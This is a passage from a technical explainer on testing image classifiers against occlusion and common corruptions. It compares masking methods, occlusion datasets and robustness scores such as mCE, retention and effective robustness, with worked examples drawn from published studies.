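Another experiment by Naseer and colleagues suggests that the black pixels themselves reduce accuracy. They shrank each test image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black square of 224 by 224. This kept the whole scene but lost fine detail. Average accuracy over the four corners was 62.9% for DeiT-S and 5.4% for ResNet-50. The smaller size of the objects may explain some of the drop, but the most obvious change is the black area, which covers two thirds of the square.

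Jain and colleagues blacked out half of the patches in ImageNet validation images at random and examined ResNet-50's wrong answers. The validation set has the same number of images in every class, so a good classifier gives each label about equally often. With the patches blacked out, ResNet-50 gave a few labels disproportionately often, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network was responding to the black squares, which make a photograph look somewhat like a crossword. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

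Two further measurements support this reading. ResNet-50 changed its answers quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was blacked out, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the old ones. Seeing less of a dog could explain why the model confuses one breed with another, but not why it answers "jigsaw puzzle".

#### Changing the fill value

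Jain and colleagues also tried replacing black with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image, or a new random colour for every pixel. The results closely resembled those for black. Blurring regions instead of filling them with a colour reduced the bias, but blur doesn't fully remove their content, and a person could still roughly tell what a fully blurred image showed.

"Zero" is also an ambiguous fill. It means black in a raw image, but many programs subtract the average colour before passing the image to the network, and after that step zero means the average colour. If an experimenter reports only that the missing pixels were "set to zero", readers can't tell which colour was used.

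Vision transformers make fill values unnecessary because they process an image as a set of tokens. The experimenter can discard the tokens of the removed patches and pass on only the rest, with their original positions. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer's predictions were no longer concentrated on a few labels, and those that changed tended to change to a related class. Blacking out the patches biased the transformer more than dropping the tokens did, but its bias was still much smaller than the ResNet's.

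Dropping tokens comes closest to measuring the effect of missing information alone. It barely resembles real occlusion, such as a lamp post in front of a car, because a real object adds its own appearance to the image and because someone has to specify which tokens to drop.

#### Retraining on masked images

The other way to make a mask less unfamiliar to a classifier is to train with it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used this approach in ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to evaluate methods that rank an image's pixels by importance. A common check was to delete the top-ranked pixels and measure how far accuracy fell, but the fall might come from the odd appearance of the damaged images.

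ROAR replaces a chosen share of pixels with the average colour in the training images as well as the test images. It then trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training set and measures its accuracy on the damaged test set. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and averaged the results. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 90% of the pixels chosen at random, they found:

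| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 76.68% |
| Clean | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

With nine tenths of the pixels removed, a network trained on clean images loses about 76 percentage points of accuracy, while one retrained on images with pixels removed loses only 13. The remaining tenth therefore contains most of the information a network needs to identify the object, and most of the drop in the middle row comes from the mismatch between training and test images.

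Hooker and colleagues showed the same effect on artificial data. Each example had 16 features, only four of which carried any information about the label, and they deleted the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the deleted features were useless, while retraining kept it steady until they deleted the first useful feature.

The retrained network may have learned to use clues that the original ignored, so the 13 points do not measure how much of the original network's accuracy drop came from lost information. ROAR can also hide the importance of a feature that has a duplicate elsewhere in the image, since accuracy may not drop until both copies are removed. When the mask follows the outline of the object, its shape could reveal the label to a network trained on such masks.

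Retraining a classifier on images with missing patches means the experiment no longer tests a model trained only on clean data. Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50 could lose far more patches before its predictions changed if it had been trained with half of the patches blacked out. Their transformer, with the tokens for missing patches dropped, behaved almost the same with or without such training.

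### Why equal shares are not equally hard

Two masks that remove the same share of an image can differ greatly in difficulty, and which one is harder depends on whether the network was trained on such masks.

Deleting scattered pixels destroys less information than deleting a solid block. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the remaining pixels show roughly what the missing ones looked like. Deleting a block removes pixels along with their neighbours, and if that region was the only one that distinguished two breeds of dog, the rest of the image can't make up for the loss. This explains how a retrained ResNet-50 could reach 63.53% accuracy with only a random tenth of the pixels.

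*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides some indirect evidence on the effect of removing solid regions. It applied ROAR to CIFAR-10 with several methods of ranking pixels. With three of the rankings, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. With others it dropped sooner, and the most damaging rankings were smooth ones, which tend to remove connected areas. When the researchers smoothed one of the less damaging rankings, it became about as damaging as the other smooth ones. This is consistent with the idea that removing a connected area loses more information than removing scattered pixels, though the rankings also differed in which parts of the image they removed first.

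For a network trained only on whole images, removing scattered pixels is often a harder test than removing contiguous regions. Naseer and colleagues found that models did worse overall with half of the single pixels missing than with half of the patches missing. This is probably because scattered holes damage almost every small neighbourhood of the image. If each pixel has a 50% chance of being removed, a square of three by three pixels remains intact with probability 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. A solid block covering half of the image leaves almost half of these squares intact. The early filters of a convolutional network work on such small squares, so scattered deletion gives them false edges nearly everywhere.

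A recent test of CLIP models shows the same pattern. CLIP models learn from pairs of images and captions, and can classify a picture by comparing it with the written name of each class. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested several of them on 18 types of vehicle. They covered the images with grey in five patterns, from 0 to 100% in steps of 5%, and summarised each accuracy curve as its average height divided by clean accuracy. A score of 100% would mean that covering the image did not affect accuracy.

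For one mid-sized transformer, with a clean accuracy of 81.0%, the scores were:

| Pattern of grey | Score |
|---|---|
| Snow: dots one to three pixels wide | 60.4% |
| Rain: thin, nearly vertical streaks | 62.2% |
| Random cells of a 10-by-10 grid | 76.7% |
| One block growing from left to right | 78.8% |
| Six vertical bars | 81.1% |

With about 80% of the image covered, the model lost 60.2 percentage points under rain but only 21.6 under bars. The grid cells are also scattered, but they did little more harm than the solid block. Each cell is about 22 pixels wide, and the gaps between cells are at least that wide. The fineness of the pattern seems to do more harm than the scattering.

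The same experiment allows a fair comparison of designs, because a convolutional CLIP model and a transformer had the same clean accuracy, 34.8%. Their scores were close for the growing block, at 72.2% and 74.8%, but under snow the convolutional model scored 38.2% and the transformer 60.0%. The advantage that PatchDrop found for transformers thus depends on the shape of the holes. Small differences may not be reliable, because the dataset has roughly 50 photographs per vehicle and each test was run once.

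Extra training on unoccluded images can make a model less accurate on occluded ones. van Woerden and colleagues took a CLIP model that recognised 55.6% of clean vehicle images without special training, and trained only its final layer on such images. Clean accuracy rose to 84.0%, but when snow covered 30% of the image, the trained model's accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 49.1% for the original. Training all the layers instead raised clean accuracy to 93.3%, and the resulting model did at least as well as the original at every level of snow.

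### Objects in front of objects

Grey dots and black squares don't look much like leaves or people, which have distinct shapes and textures. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) measured how much the texture matters. They covered photographs of 196 types of car with irregular masks, filled either with plain grey or with cut-outs of vegetation, smoke or rubble. When the masked area stays the same and only the fill changes, any difference in accuracy comes from the occluder's appearance.

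A classifier trained on unoccluded cars performed worst when vegetation or rubble covered parts of the cars. Smoke reduced its performance less, and plain grey masks much less. Maps of the network's attention suggest an explanation, as attention stayed on the visible parts of the car under grey masks but often shifted to the vegetation or rubble.

This comparison partly reverses the conclusion from the black squares. A plain mask is unusual enough to mislead some networks, but a real object blocking the view may lower accuracy more. Accuracy under grey or black masks can therefore overestimate how well a classifier recognises partly hidden objects, such as a car behind a bush.

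OASIC is a method to reduce the accuracy lost to occlusion. It compares each test image with clean reference images to find the regions that don't look like a car, paints them grey, and estimates how much of the image they cover. It then uses this estimate to choose one of several classifiers, each trained with grey masks covering up to a different share of the image. Averaged over occlusion levels up to 90% of the image, its accuracy was 23.7 points higher than that of a classifier trained on unoccluded cars, and 18.5 points higher than that of one trained on cars behind vegetation.

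The gain doesn't show what clean training can achieve, because all but one of the classifiers in the collection were trained on masked images. The method also depends on finding the occluder, which becomes hard when much of the image is covered and the method would be most useful. With rubble over 20% of the image, the detector ranked a randomly chosen covered pixel as more likely to be occluded than an uncovered one in 94% of cases. At 80% coverage, it did so in 58% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

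#### Two datasets with realistic occluders

Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, made two test sets to measure robustness to occlusion. For the Superimposed Masked Dataset, they pasted cut-out objects over the ImageNet validation images to cover about 10%, 20% or 30% of each picture. The objects, which include drones, popcorn, skateboards and graduation caps, don't belong to any ImageNet class, so a classifier can't be marked wrong for correctly naming the pasted object.

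The Realistic Occlusion Dataset contains real photographs of more than 40 objects from 16 classes, such as bananas, hammers and laptops. Each object appears on a table in 13 photographs. One is unobstructed, and in the other 12 a red or blue block of wood or piece of cardboard moves step by step across the view.

The table compares two modern designs, ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) and Swin (a transformer), each in two sizes. The third test set, NVD, consists of computer-generated scenes in which one object is in front of another.

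| Model | Clean ImageNet | Superimposed Masked Dataset | Realistic Occlusion Dataset | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 82.1% | 47.6% | 40.4% | 25.4% |
| Swin, tiny | 81.2% | 56.5% | 41.9% | 18.4% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 83.1% | 49.4% | 48.4% | 21.9% |
| Swin, small | 83.2% | 60.4% | 44.3% | 20.5% |

The columns use different scoring rules. For the clean and superimposed images, only the model's first answer counts. For the other two sets, an image counts as correct if the right label is among the model's first five answers.

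On the pasted objects, the transformers lead ConvNeXt by 9 to 11 points. On the real photographs, the tiny Swin is slightly ahead and the small Swin is 4 points behind. On the generated scenes, ConvNeXt leads in both sizes. The clear advantage that transformers have in PatchDrop does not appear with blocks on a table. The photographs aren't enough to show that ConvNeXt is better either, because with only about 40 objects, a few unusual ones could move the averages by several points.

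Accuracies of 40–48% with five guesses are low, but the blocks may not be the main cause, because the photographs also differ from ImageNet in viewpoint, lighting and background. Comparing each occluded view with the unobstructed photograph of the same object could separate the effect of the blocks from these other effects, which an average over the occluded views can't do.

Lee and colleagues also tried to make the networks better at ignoring occluders by replacing patches of the training images with patches from other photographs. This raised the tiny ConvNeXt from 47.6% to 48.9% on the pasted objects and from 40.4% to 42.6% on the real photographs. The small ConvNeXt gained less than a point on the pasted objects and nothing on the real photographs.

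Even the unmodified models in the table were trained on some images with missing areas, because their standard training recipe included random erasing, which overwrites a random rectangle in an image. This step is now so common that a published model described only as "trained on ImageNet" may have been trained on many partly occluded images. Anyone who wants to test clean training has to check the recipe or retrain the model.

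### Which test for which question

The choice of test depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Will the classifier survive a sensor with dead pixels? | Keep the clean-trained model fixed and delete random pixels, using the value that the faulty sensor produces |
| Does the visible part contain enough information to name the object? | Retrain on masked images, as in ROAR |
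| Can a given transformer recognise an object from fragments, without the distraction of a mask? | Drop the tokens of the removed patches |
| How much harm does the look of the mask do? | Keep the masks the same and change the fill value |
| Does the classifier rely on the object or on the background? | Remove equal areas of each |
| Will it recognise objects behind other objects? | Photograph the same objects with and without real occluders |

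For a clean-trained classifier, the most informative arrangement combines several rows. Suppose a model is right on 80% of whole images, on 30% with black squares and on 55% with grey squares in the same places. Both sets of squares remove the same information, so at least 25 of the 50 points lost with black squares come from the fill value. If a network of the same design reaches 70% after retraining on images with the black squares, the masked images contain enough information for that score, and the clean-trained model failed to use it.

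## How are the results turned into a score?

Testing a classifier on ImageNet-C yields 76 error rates, one on the clean images and 75 on the corrupted ones. To rank classifiers, researchers reduce these to a single number. They use several formulas, and two formulas can rank the same pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

The table shows two invented classifiers, A and B, and an older one that serves as the baseline. Each figure for blur and noise is an average over the five severities.

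| Classifier | Clean error | Error on blur | Error on noise | Mean of blur and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 25% | 42% | 48% | 45% |
| Baseline | 43.5% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

### Mean accuracy and Corruption Error

The simplest score is the mean accuracy over all corruptions and severities, which is 60% for A and 55% for B. It has long been the usual choice. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) counted 28 classification studies that used plain accuracy and seven that used mCE.

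The main score of Hendrycks and Dietterich, mCE, allows for some corruptions being harder than others by dividing a classifier's errors by those of a baseline, which for ImageNet-C is AlexNet. Let E(s,c) be the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and B(s,c) the baseline's. Then

CE for corruption c = 100 × (sum of E(s,c) over the five severities) / (sum of B(s,c) over the five severities),

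and mCE is the average of the CEs over all corruptions. Classifier A has a CE of 20/80 = 25 on blur and 60/80 = 75 on noise, so its mCE is 50. B's CEs are 52.5 and 60, and its mCE is 56. Lower is better, and a value above 100 means that the classifier does worse than the baseline. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has an mCE of 104.4 on ImageNet-C.

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that, averaged over the corruptions, it makes 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rate on each corruption, and multiplying that rate by ResNet-50's CE gives ResNet-50's error rate. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 has a CE of 80 and AlexNet mislabels 88.6% of images, so ResNet-50 mislabels about 71%. On brightness, the same calculation gives 0.57 × 56.5%, or about 32%. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 mislabels about 61% of the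 images, not 76.7%.

### Measuring the loss

A classifier can earn a good mean accuracy or mCE simply by being very accurate on clean images. Relative mCE is meant to remove this advantage by counting only the rise in error:

relative CE for corruption c = 100 × (sum of [E(s,c) − clean E] over the five severities) / (sum of [B(s,c) − clean B] over the five severities).

The square brackets show that the clean error is subtracted at each of the five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich printed the formula without them, so a reader could think that the clean error is subtracted only once, from the sum of the five errors. Their published results show that it is subtracted every time. ResNet-50's mean error on Gaussian noise is about 70.9% and its clean error is 23.9%, while AlexNet's figures are 88.6% and 43.5%. Subtracting at every severity gives 47.0/45.1, or 104%, which matches the published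 value, whereas subtracting once would give 83%. de Andrade, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) print the formula with the brackets in *From Code to Field*.

In the example, corruption raises A's error by 30 points, B's by 20 and the baseline's by 36.5. A's relative mCE is therefore 82 and B's is 55.

Retention compares a classifier with itself, without a baseline:

retention = mean accuracy on corrupted images / accuracy on clean images.

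A keeps 60/90 = 0.67 of its clean accuracy, and B keeps 55/75 = 0.73. This measure has several names. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) introduced it for object detectors as "relative performance under corruption". *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of models that reason about scientific images, reports one minus this ratio as "predictive degradation". *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) also reports one minus the ratio, and argues that this is fairer than average accuracy because it separates the damage done by corruption from base performance.

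Retention, the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps on corrupted images, can mislead when models differ in clean accuracy. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024), a CLIP model retained 66.8% of its clean accuracy over ten corruptions, and a ResNet-50 retained 66.1%. But the ResNet-50 labelled more of the corrupted images correctly, 53.0% against 45.6%, because its clean accuracy was 80.1% and the CLIP model's was 68.3%.

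A program that answers "dog" to every picture has a retention of 100% and a relative mCE of zero. Retention also depends on the number of classes. If a classifier has 90% clean accuracy but can only guess on corrupted images, its retention is 11% with ten classes and 0.1% with 1,000.

### The worst corruption and the expected accuracy

Worst-corruption accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the corruption it handles worst. It is 40% for A and 52% for B, both on noise. Average accuracy on any mixture of the tested corruptions is at least this high, so the score is useful when nobody knows which corruption will be most common. However, it depends on a single corruption, so adding one very harsh type to the test can lower it sharply.

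Worst-corruption accuracy is also milder than a true worst case, in which an opponent picks the corruption separately for each image. In the earlier example with 100 images, worst-corruption accuracy is 48%, but such an opponent brings accuracy down to 44%.

Effective robustness takes clean accuracy into account in a different way from relative mCE and retention. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a distribution shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The latter is still more accurate after the shift, but only by one point, although it started ten points ahead. Their score measures whether a model does better than its clean accuracy would lead one to expect:

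effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(clean accuracy).

Here β(p) is the accuracy that an ordinary model with clean accuracy p would reach on the shifted images. To estimate it, Taori and colleagues tested 78 ordinary ImageNet models on clean and shifted images and fitted a line through the results. Before fitting, they converted each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

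Suppose the line for the invented example is

ln(q/(1 − q)) = 0.5 × ln(p/(1 − p)) − 0.55,

where q is the expected accuracy on corrupted images. For A, p is 0.90 and the line gives 63.4%. For B, p is 0.75 and it gives 50%. A's effective robustness is therefore 60 − 63.4 = −3.4 points, and B's is 55 − 50 = +5 points. A different collection of reference models would give a different line and might change either sign. Taori and colleagues warn that the trend can also depend on things other than clean accuracy, such as a network's design.

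A training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both clean and shifted images, if clean accuracy falls far enough. Positive effective robustness therefore doesn't by itself make a method worthwhile, so Taori and colleagues also report the plain change in shifted accuracy that the method causes. They call this relative robustness, and it is unrelated to relative mCE.

The six scores for the two classifiers are:

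| Score | A | B | Better | Question it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean corrupted accuracy | 60% | 55% | A | How often will the answer be right if all the tested corruptions are equally common? |
| mCE | 50 | 56 | A | How do its errors compare with a known model's, allowing for some corruptions being harder? |
| Relative mCE | 82 | 55 | B | How many points of accuracy go missing when conditions worsen, compared with a known model? |
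| Retention | 0.67 | 0.73 | B | What share of normal accuracy is left? |
| Worst-corruption accuracy | 40% | 52% | B | How bad could it get if one of these corruptions took over? |
| Effective robustness | −3.4 | +5.0 | B | Is the model more robust than others of its clean accuracy? |

B does better on four of the six, but A is usually the better choice for someone who has to install one of the two, because it makes fewer mistakes on clean images, on blurred images and on average. A researcher looking for a training method to build on may find B more interesting.

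### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

The best-known conflict between these scores is in the original ImageNet-C results of 2019. ResNet-50 had a lower clean error than AlexNet (23.9% versus 43.5%) and a lower mCE (76.7 versus 100), but a higher relative mCE (105 versus 100).

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE, and that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". Networks had become better at recognising objects in both clean and corrupted images, but corruption still lowered their accuracy by about as many percentage points as before.

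The objection is that a loss measured in points penalises models that start high. AlexNet labels only 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it can't lose more than 56.5 points, while ResNet-50 has 76.1 to lose. The published figures allow several other comparisons:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Mean corrupted accuracy | 21.1% | 39.0% |
| Loss in points | 35.4 | 37.1 |
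| Retention | 37% | 51% |
| Corrupted error divided by clean error | 1.8 | 2.6 |

AlexNet and ResNet-50 are about equally robust when measured by points lost. ResNet-50 is clearly more robust when measured by retention, but clearly less robust when measured by the ratio of errors. All three measures use the same four error rates, and the data don't show which measure is right. Effective robustness doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because AlexNet and the plain ResNets are among the kinds of ordinary model used to define the line, so they should lie close to it almost by construction.

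ResNet-50 classifies nearly twice as many corrupted images correctly as AlexNet, though corruption still halves its accuracy. The finding of no progress also doesn't apply to every network in the 2019 paper. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. DenseNet-121 also beat ResNet-50, with an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8, but its clean error was slightly higher, at 25.6%, so clean accuracy can't explain the improvement.

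A more extreme case comes from mango leaf disease classification, where de Andrade and colleagues tested five networks on 19 corruptions, with ResNet-101 as the baseline. A small specialised network called LCNN had a clean error of 0.5% and the best mCE, 48.9, but a relative mCE of 134.7. ResNet-101 had the best relative mCE, 100, and the highest clean error of the five, 31.9%.

On images with altered brightness, LCNN's CE was 48 and its relative CE was 344. These values imply that ResNet-101's error rose from 32% to about 37%, and LCNN's from 0.5% to about 18%. LCNN's error rose more than three times as much as ResNet-101's, but LCNN still made about half as many mistakes. A farmer who wants a correct diagnosis should therefore prefer LCNN, though the large rise in its error is a good reason to look at how it handles brightness. The scores may make all five networks look more robust than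 they are, because the corrupted set includes copies of all 4,000 photographs, and the networks had trained on most of the originals.

### One name, several formulas

Hendrycks and Dietterich allow any baseline for mCE, even a hypothetical classifier that is always wrong. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses that baseline, which makes mCE an average error rate. ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C would then be about 61 instead of 76.7. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) uses the same name for both versions, dividing by AlexNet's errors for ImageNet-C but not for a 100-class version of it.

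The word "relative" can also mislead. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of tissue images, defines "relative corruption error" as the corrupted error divided by the clean error. Classifier A would score 4.0 and B 1.8. This ratio becomes unstable for very accurate models. If clean error falls from 2% to 1% and corrupted error stays the same, the score doubles even though the model has improved.

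Formulas that look alike can differ in the order of their steps. The 2021 systematic review prints mean corruption error (mCE) with a separate division by the baseline's error at each severity, while the original formula adds up the errors across severities first and divides once. Dividing at each severity gives mild corruption more influence on the score, because the baseline makes fewer errors there.

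A table of clean and corrupted error rates avoids most of this confusion, since readers can calculate whichever score they need. The 2019 object-detection benchmark ranks models by their performance on corrupted images and also requires entrants to submit clean performance and retention. *CrowdCC* (2026), which tests programs that count people in crowds, reports the average error under corruption, the percentage increase over the clean error, and an mCE relative to a fixed reference model.

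### What an equal average assumes

ImageNet-C's mean accuracy weights all 75 combinations of corruption and severity equally. This average is right only where the most severe impulse noise is as common as a slight change in brightness. The 2021 review objects that natural conditions vary widely in how often they occur and how much harm they do.

If the frequencies are known, the score should use them:

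weighted accuracy = sum of w(s,c) × accuracy(s,c) over all corruptions and severities,

where w(s,c) is the share of corrupted images with corruption c at severity s, and the weights add up to 1. Where some mistakes cost more than others, the same sum can use error rates, each multiplied by the cost of a mistake under that condition.

The weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a share n of the corrupted images in the example are noisy and the rest are blurred. A's error is then 20 + 40n percent and B's is 42 + 6n percent. These are equal when n is about 0.65, so B is better only if more than about 65% of the corrupted images are noisy. The calculation should also include clean images. If half of all the images are clean, A has a lower overall error even when every corrupted image is noisy (35% against 36.5%).

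The same thing happens with real networks. The figures below are calculated from the published CEs of two networks from the 2019 study. In the last row, 70% of the corrupted images are foggy, 20% have altered brightness and 10% show snow, a mix that a camera on a mountain road might record.

| Error on | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 61.4% | 63.9% |
| Brightness | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| Snow | 77.2% | 74.6% |
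| All 15 corruptions, equal weights | 70.2% | 66.9% |
| Mountain-road mixture | 58.4% | 60.0% |

ResNet-18 wins by over three points with equal weights, and VGG-19 wins by a point and a half on the mountain road.

Dividing by a baseline introduces further weights. Because AlexNet makes far fewer errors on brightness than on impulse noise, one extra point of error adds 1.8 to the CE for brightness but only 1.1 to the CE for impulse noise. In relative mCE, a point of error on brightness counts nearly four times as much as one on impulse noise, because AlexNet's error rises by 13 points on brightness and by almost 49 on impulse noise. These weights are unrelated to how often either corruption occurs.

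The choice of corruption types sets weights too. In ImageNet-C, blurs and noises together make up almost half of the score.

### Probabilistic robustness

A related score applies the idea of frequencies to each image separately. Let x be an image with label y, and let δ be a random change to its pixels, drawn from a stated distribution and no larger than a limit γ. The probabilistic robustness of the classifier f at x is

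P( f(x + δ) = y ),

and the score for a whole test set is the average over its images. To estimate it, an experimenter draws many random changes and counts how often the label stays correct. If a classifier is right for 990 of 1,000 noisy versions of a picture, its probabilistic robustness there is about 0.99. Its adversarial robustness at the same picture is zero, since at least one permitted change defeats it. ImageNet-C's published files contain only one noisy version of each picture per noise type and severity, so they reveal little about such variation within a single picture.

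The result depends on the distribution of δ, which is rarely known in practice. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore search a set of possible distributions for the one that gives the lowest score. They prove that if the set includes every distribution within the size limit, this score equals the adversarial worst case. Worst-corruption accuracy is similarly the lowest average accuracy that any weighting of the tested corruptions can produce.

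Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, applied the score to PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 small images of bowel tissue in nine classes. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 and tested them on 7,180 images, with these results:

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
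| Altered saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Higher brightness | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Lower brightness | 76.8% | 77.0% |

ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 90.7% on clean images to 40% under motion blur, a drop that couldn't be predicted from the clean figure alone. ResNet-50 had the higher clean accuracy, but its lead under corruption ranged from about six points for defocus to zero for saturation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a better clean result doesn't necessarily mean better robustness.

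Two networks are weak evidence for that, and their results are consistent with using clean accuracy as a rough guide. The more accurate network did clearly better on two of the five corruptions, and the gaps on the other three are small enough to be chance. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it compares 229 models trained in 13 ways. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, raised probabilistic robustness but lowered clean accuracy. Anyone choosing among those models by clean accuracy alone could easily pass over the more robust ones.

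## Why do different sets of corruptions rank the same models differently?

ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types, but images can be damaged in an unlimited number of ways, so any such list is a small sample. A different sample can produce a different ranking. For example, the invented classifier B beats A only if more than about 65% of the corrupted images are noisy. So A would win on a benchmark with three blurs and one noise, but B would win on one with three noises and one blur.

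Corruptions with different names can test nearly the same ability, so counting the blurs and noises on a list is not enough to find such an imbalance. In 2021, two teams published ways to measure how similar corruptions are to each other and to the altered images that developers use in training.

### The overlapping score

In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) treat two corruptions as overlapping if training on one also helps with the other. Their procedure has six steps:

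1. Make two corrupted copies of the training set, one with corruption c1 and one with corruption c2.
2. Train three networks of the same design with the same settings: m1 with c1, m2 with c2, and a standard network s on clean images only.
3. Make two corrupted copies of the test set in the same way.
4. Measure the accuracy of all three networks on the clean test set and on both corrupted ones.
5. Divide each corrupted accuracy by the same network's clean accuracy to get its retention, R.
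6. Combine the retentions into one score.

Writing R(m1, c2) for the retention of network m1 on corruption c2, the score is

overlap = ½ × { [R(m1, c2) − R(s, c2)] / [R(m2, c2) − R(s, c2)] + [R(m2, c1) − R(s, c1)] / [R(m1, c1) − R(s, c1)] },

with negative results set to 0. The first fraction is the gain on c2 from training on c1, as a share of the gain from training on c2 itself. The second fraction swaps the two corruptions. A corruption paired with itself scores 1.

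Suppose the three networks have these retentions:

| Network | Retention on noise | Retention on blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Trained with noise | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trained with blur | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Training with noise raises retention on blur by 0.10, which is 25% of the 0.40 gain from training with blur. Training with blur raises retention on noise by 0.15, which is 30% of the 0.50 gain from training with noise. The overlap between noise and blur is the average of these two shares, 0.275.

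Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They trained 30 networks, corrupting half the images in each batch, which took two weeks on one graphics processor. The patterns were very similar for the two network designs they used, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, so the overlaps don't seem to be specific to one design.

### What ImageNet-C counts several times

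The three noises overlapped strongly with one another. More surprisingly, all the corruptions that damage fine texture overlapped significantly, including the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. A training method that makes a network rely less on fine texture can therefore improve its score on more than half of the corruptions on the list.

To see whether this affects published results, Laugros and colleagues split ImageNet-C in two. The first group has the eight corruptions that overlap most with the rest of the benchmark: three noises, four blurs and pixelation. The second has the other seven. They then compared a standard ResNet-50 with four networks that earlier work had found to be robust on ImageNet-C:

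- SIN+IN trains on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on copies repainted in other styles.
- AugMix blends several randomly edited copies of each training picture.
- ANT adds noise from a distribution that it learns during training, choosing noise that is hard for the network.
- DeepAugment passes pictures through an image-processing network and distorts the signals inside it.

The table gives their Corruption Errors (CE), where lower is better. The last two columns are for two corruptions that aren't in ImageNet-C.

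| Network | Noises, blurs and pixelation | Other seven types | Border | Covered square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

DeepAugment lowered the standard network's CE by 22 points in the first group and 10 in the second. ANT lowered it by 21 points in the first and 5 in the second. DeepAugment's reduction was also proportionally larger in the first group, at 27% compared with 14%, so the standard network's higher CE there doesn't explain the difference.

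The mix of corruptions in a benchmark also determines which of two methods scores higher. ANT beats AugMix by six points on the first group and loses by three on the second. ANT therefore scores higher overall if the first group makes up more than a third of the benchmark, as it does in ImageNet-C (8 of 15 types).

Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains directly to the benchmark's imbalance, since the developers of AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment used ImageNet-C to judge their methods. That is plausible but hard to prove from the table, because ANT trains on noise and would probably have helped most with noise whatever benchmark its developers had used.

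### Borders and covered squares

An overlapping score can also show what a benchmark leaves out. If a corruption has no overlap with any in the benchmark, a good benchmark score gives no reason to expect a good result on that corruption. Laugros and colleagues checked several candidates, including rain and slanted images, and found two corruptions, both of which hide part of the image, that have zero overlap with all 15 ImageNet-C types.

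The border corruption replaces the outer 10 to 45 pixels of the image with a single random shade, covering 17% to 64% of a 224-by-224 image. The obstruction corruption places a square of a single random shade, 50 to 120 pixels wide, at a random position, covering 5% to 29% of the image.

On the covered square, the standard ResNet-50 had a CE of 63. Three of the four networks trained for robustness did worse, with CEs of 69 (SIN+IN), 71 (ANT) and 72 (DeepAugment). The fourth, AugMix, matched the standard network on the square and did better on the border, with a CE of 50 against 53. The networks' order here is nearly the reverse of their order on noises and blurs, where DeepAugment did best.

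Laugros and colleagues don't explain why networks that are more robust to ImageNet-C should do worse when squares of the image are covered. They don't report clean accuracy for the five networks, and a less accurate network would have a higher CE on every test. They also tested only one network per method. Their result still shows that a method can do much better on ImageNet-C without doing any better when something blocks the view.

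### Families of corruptions

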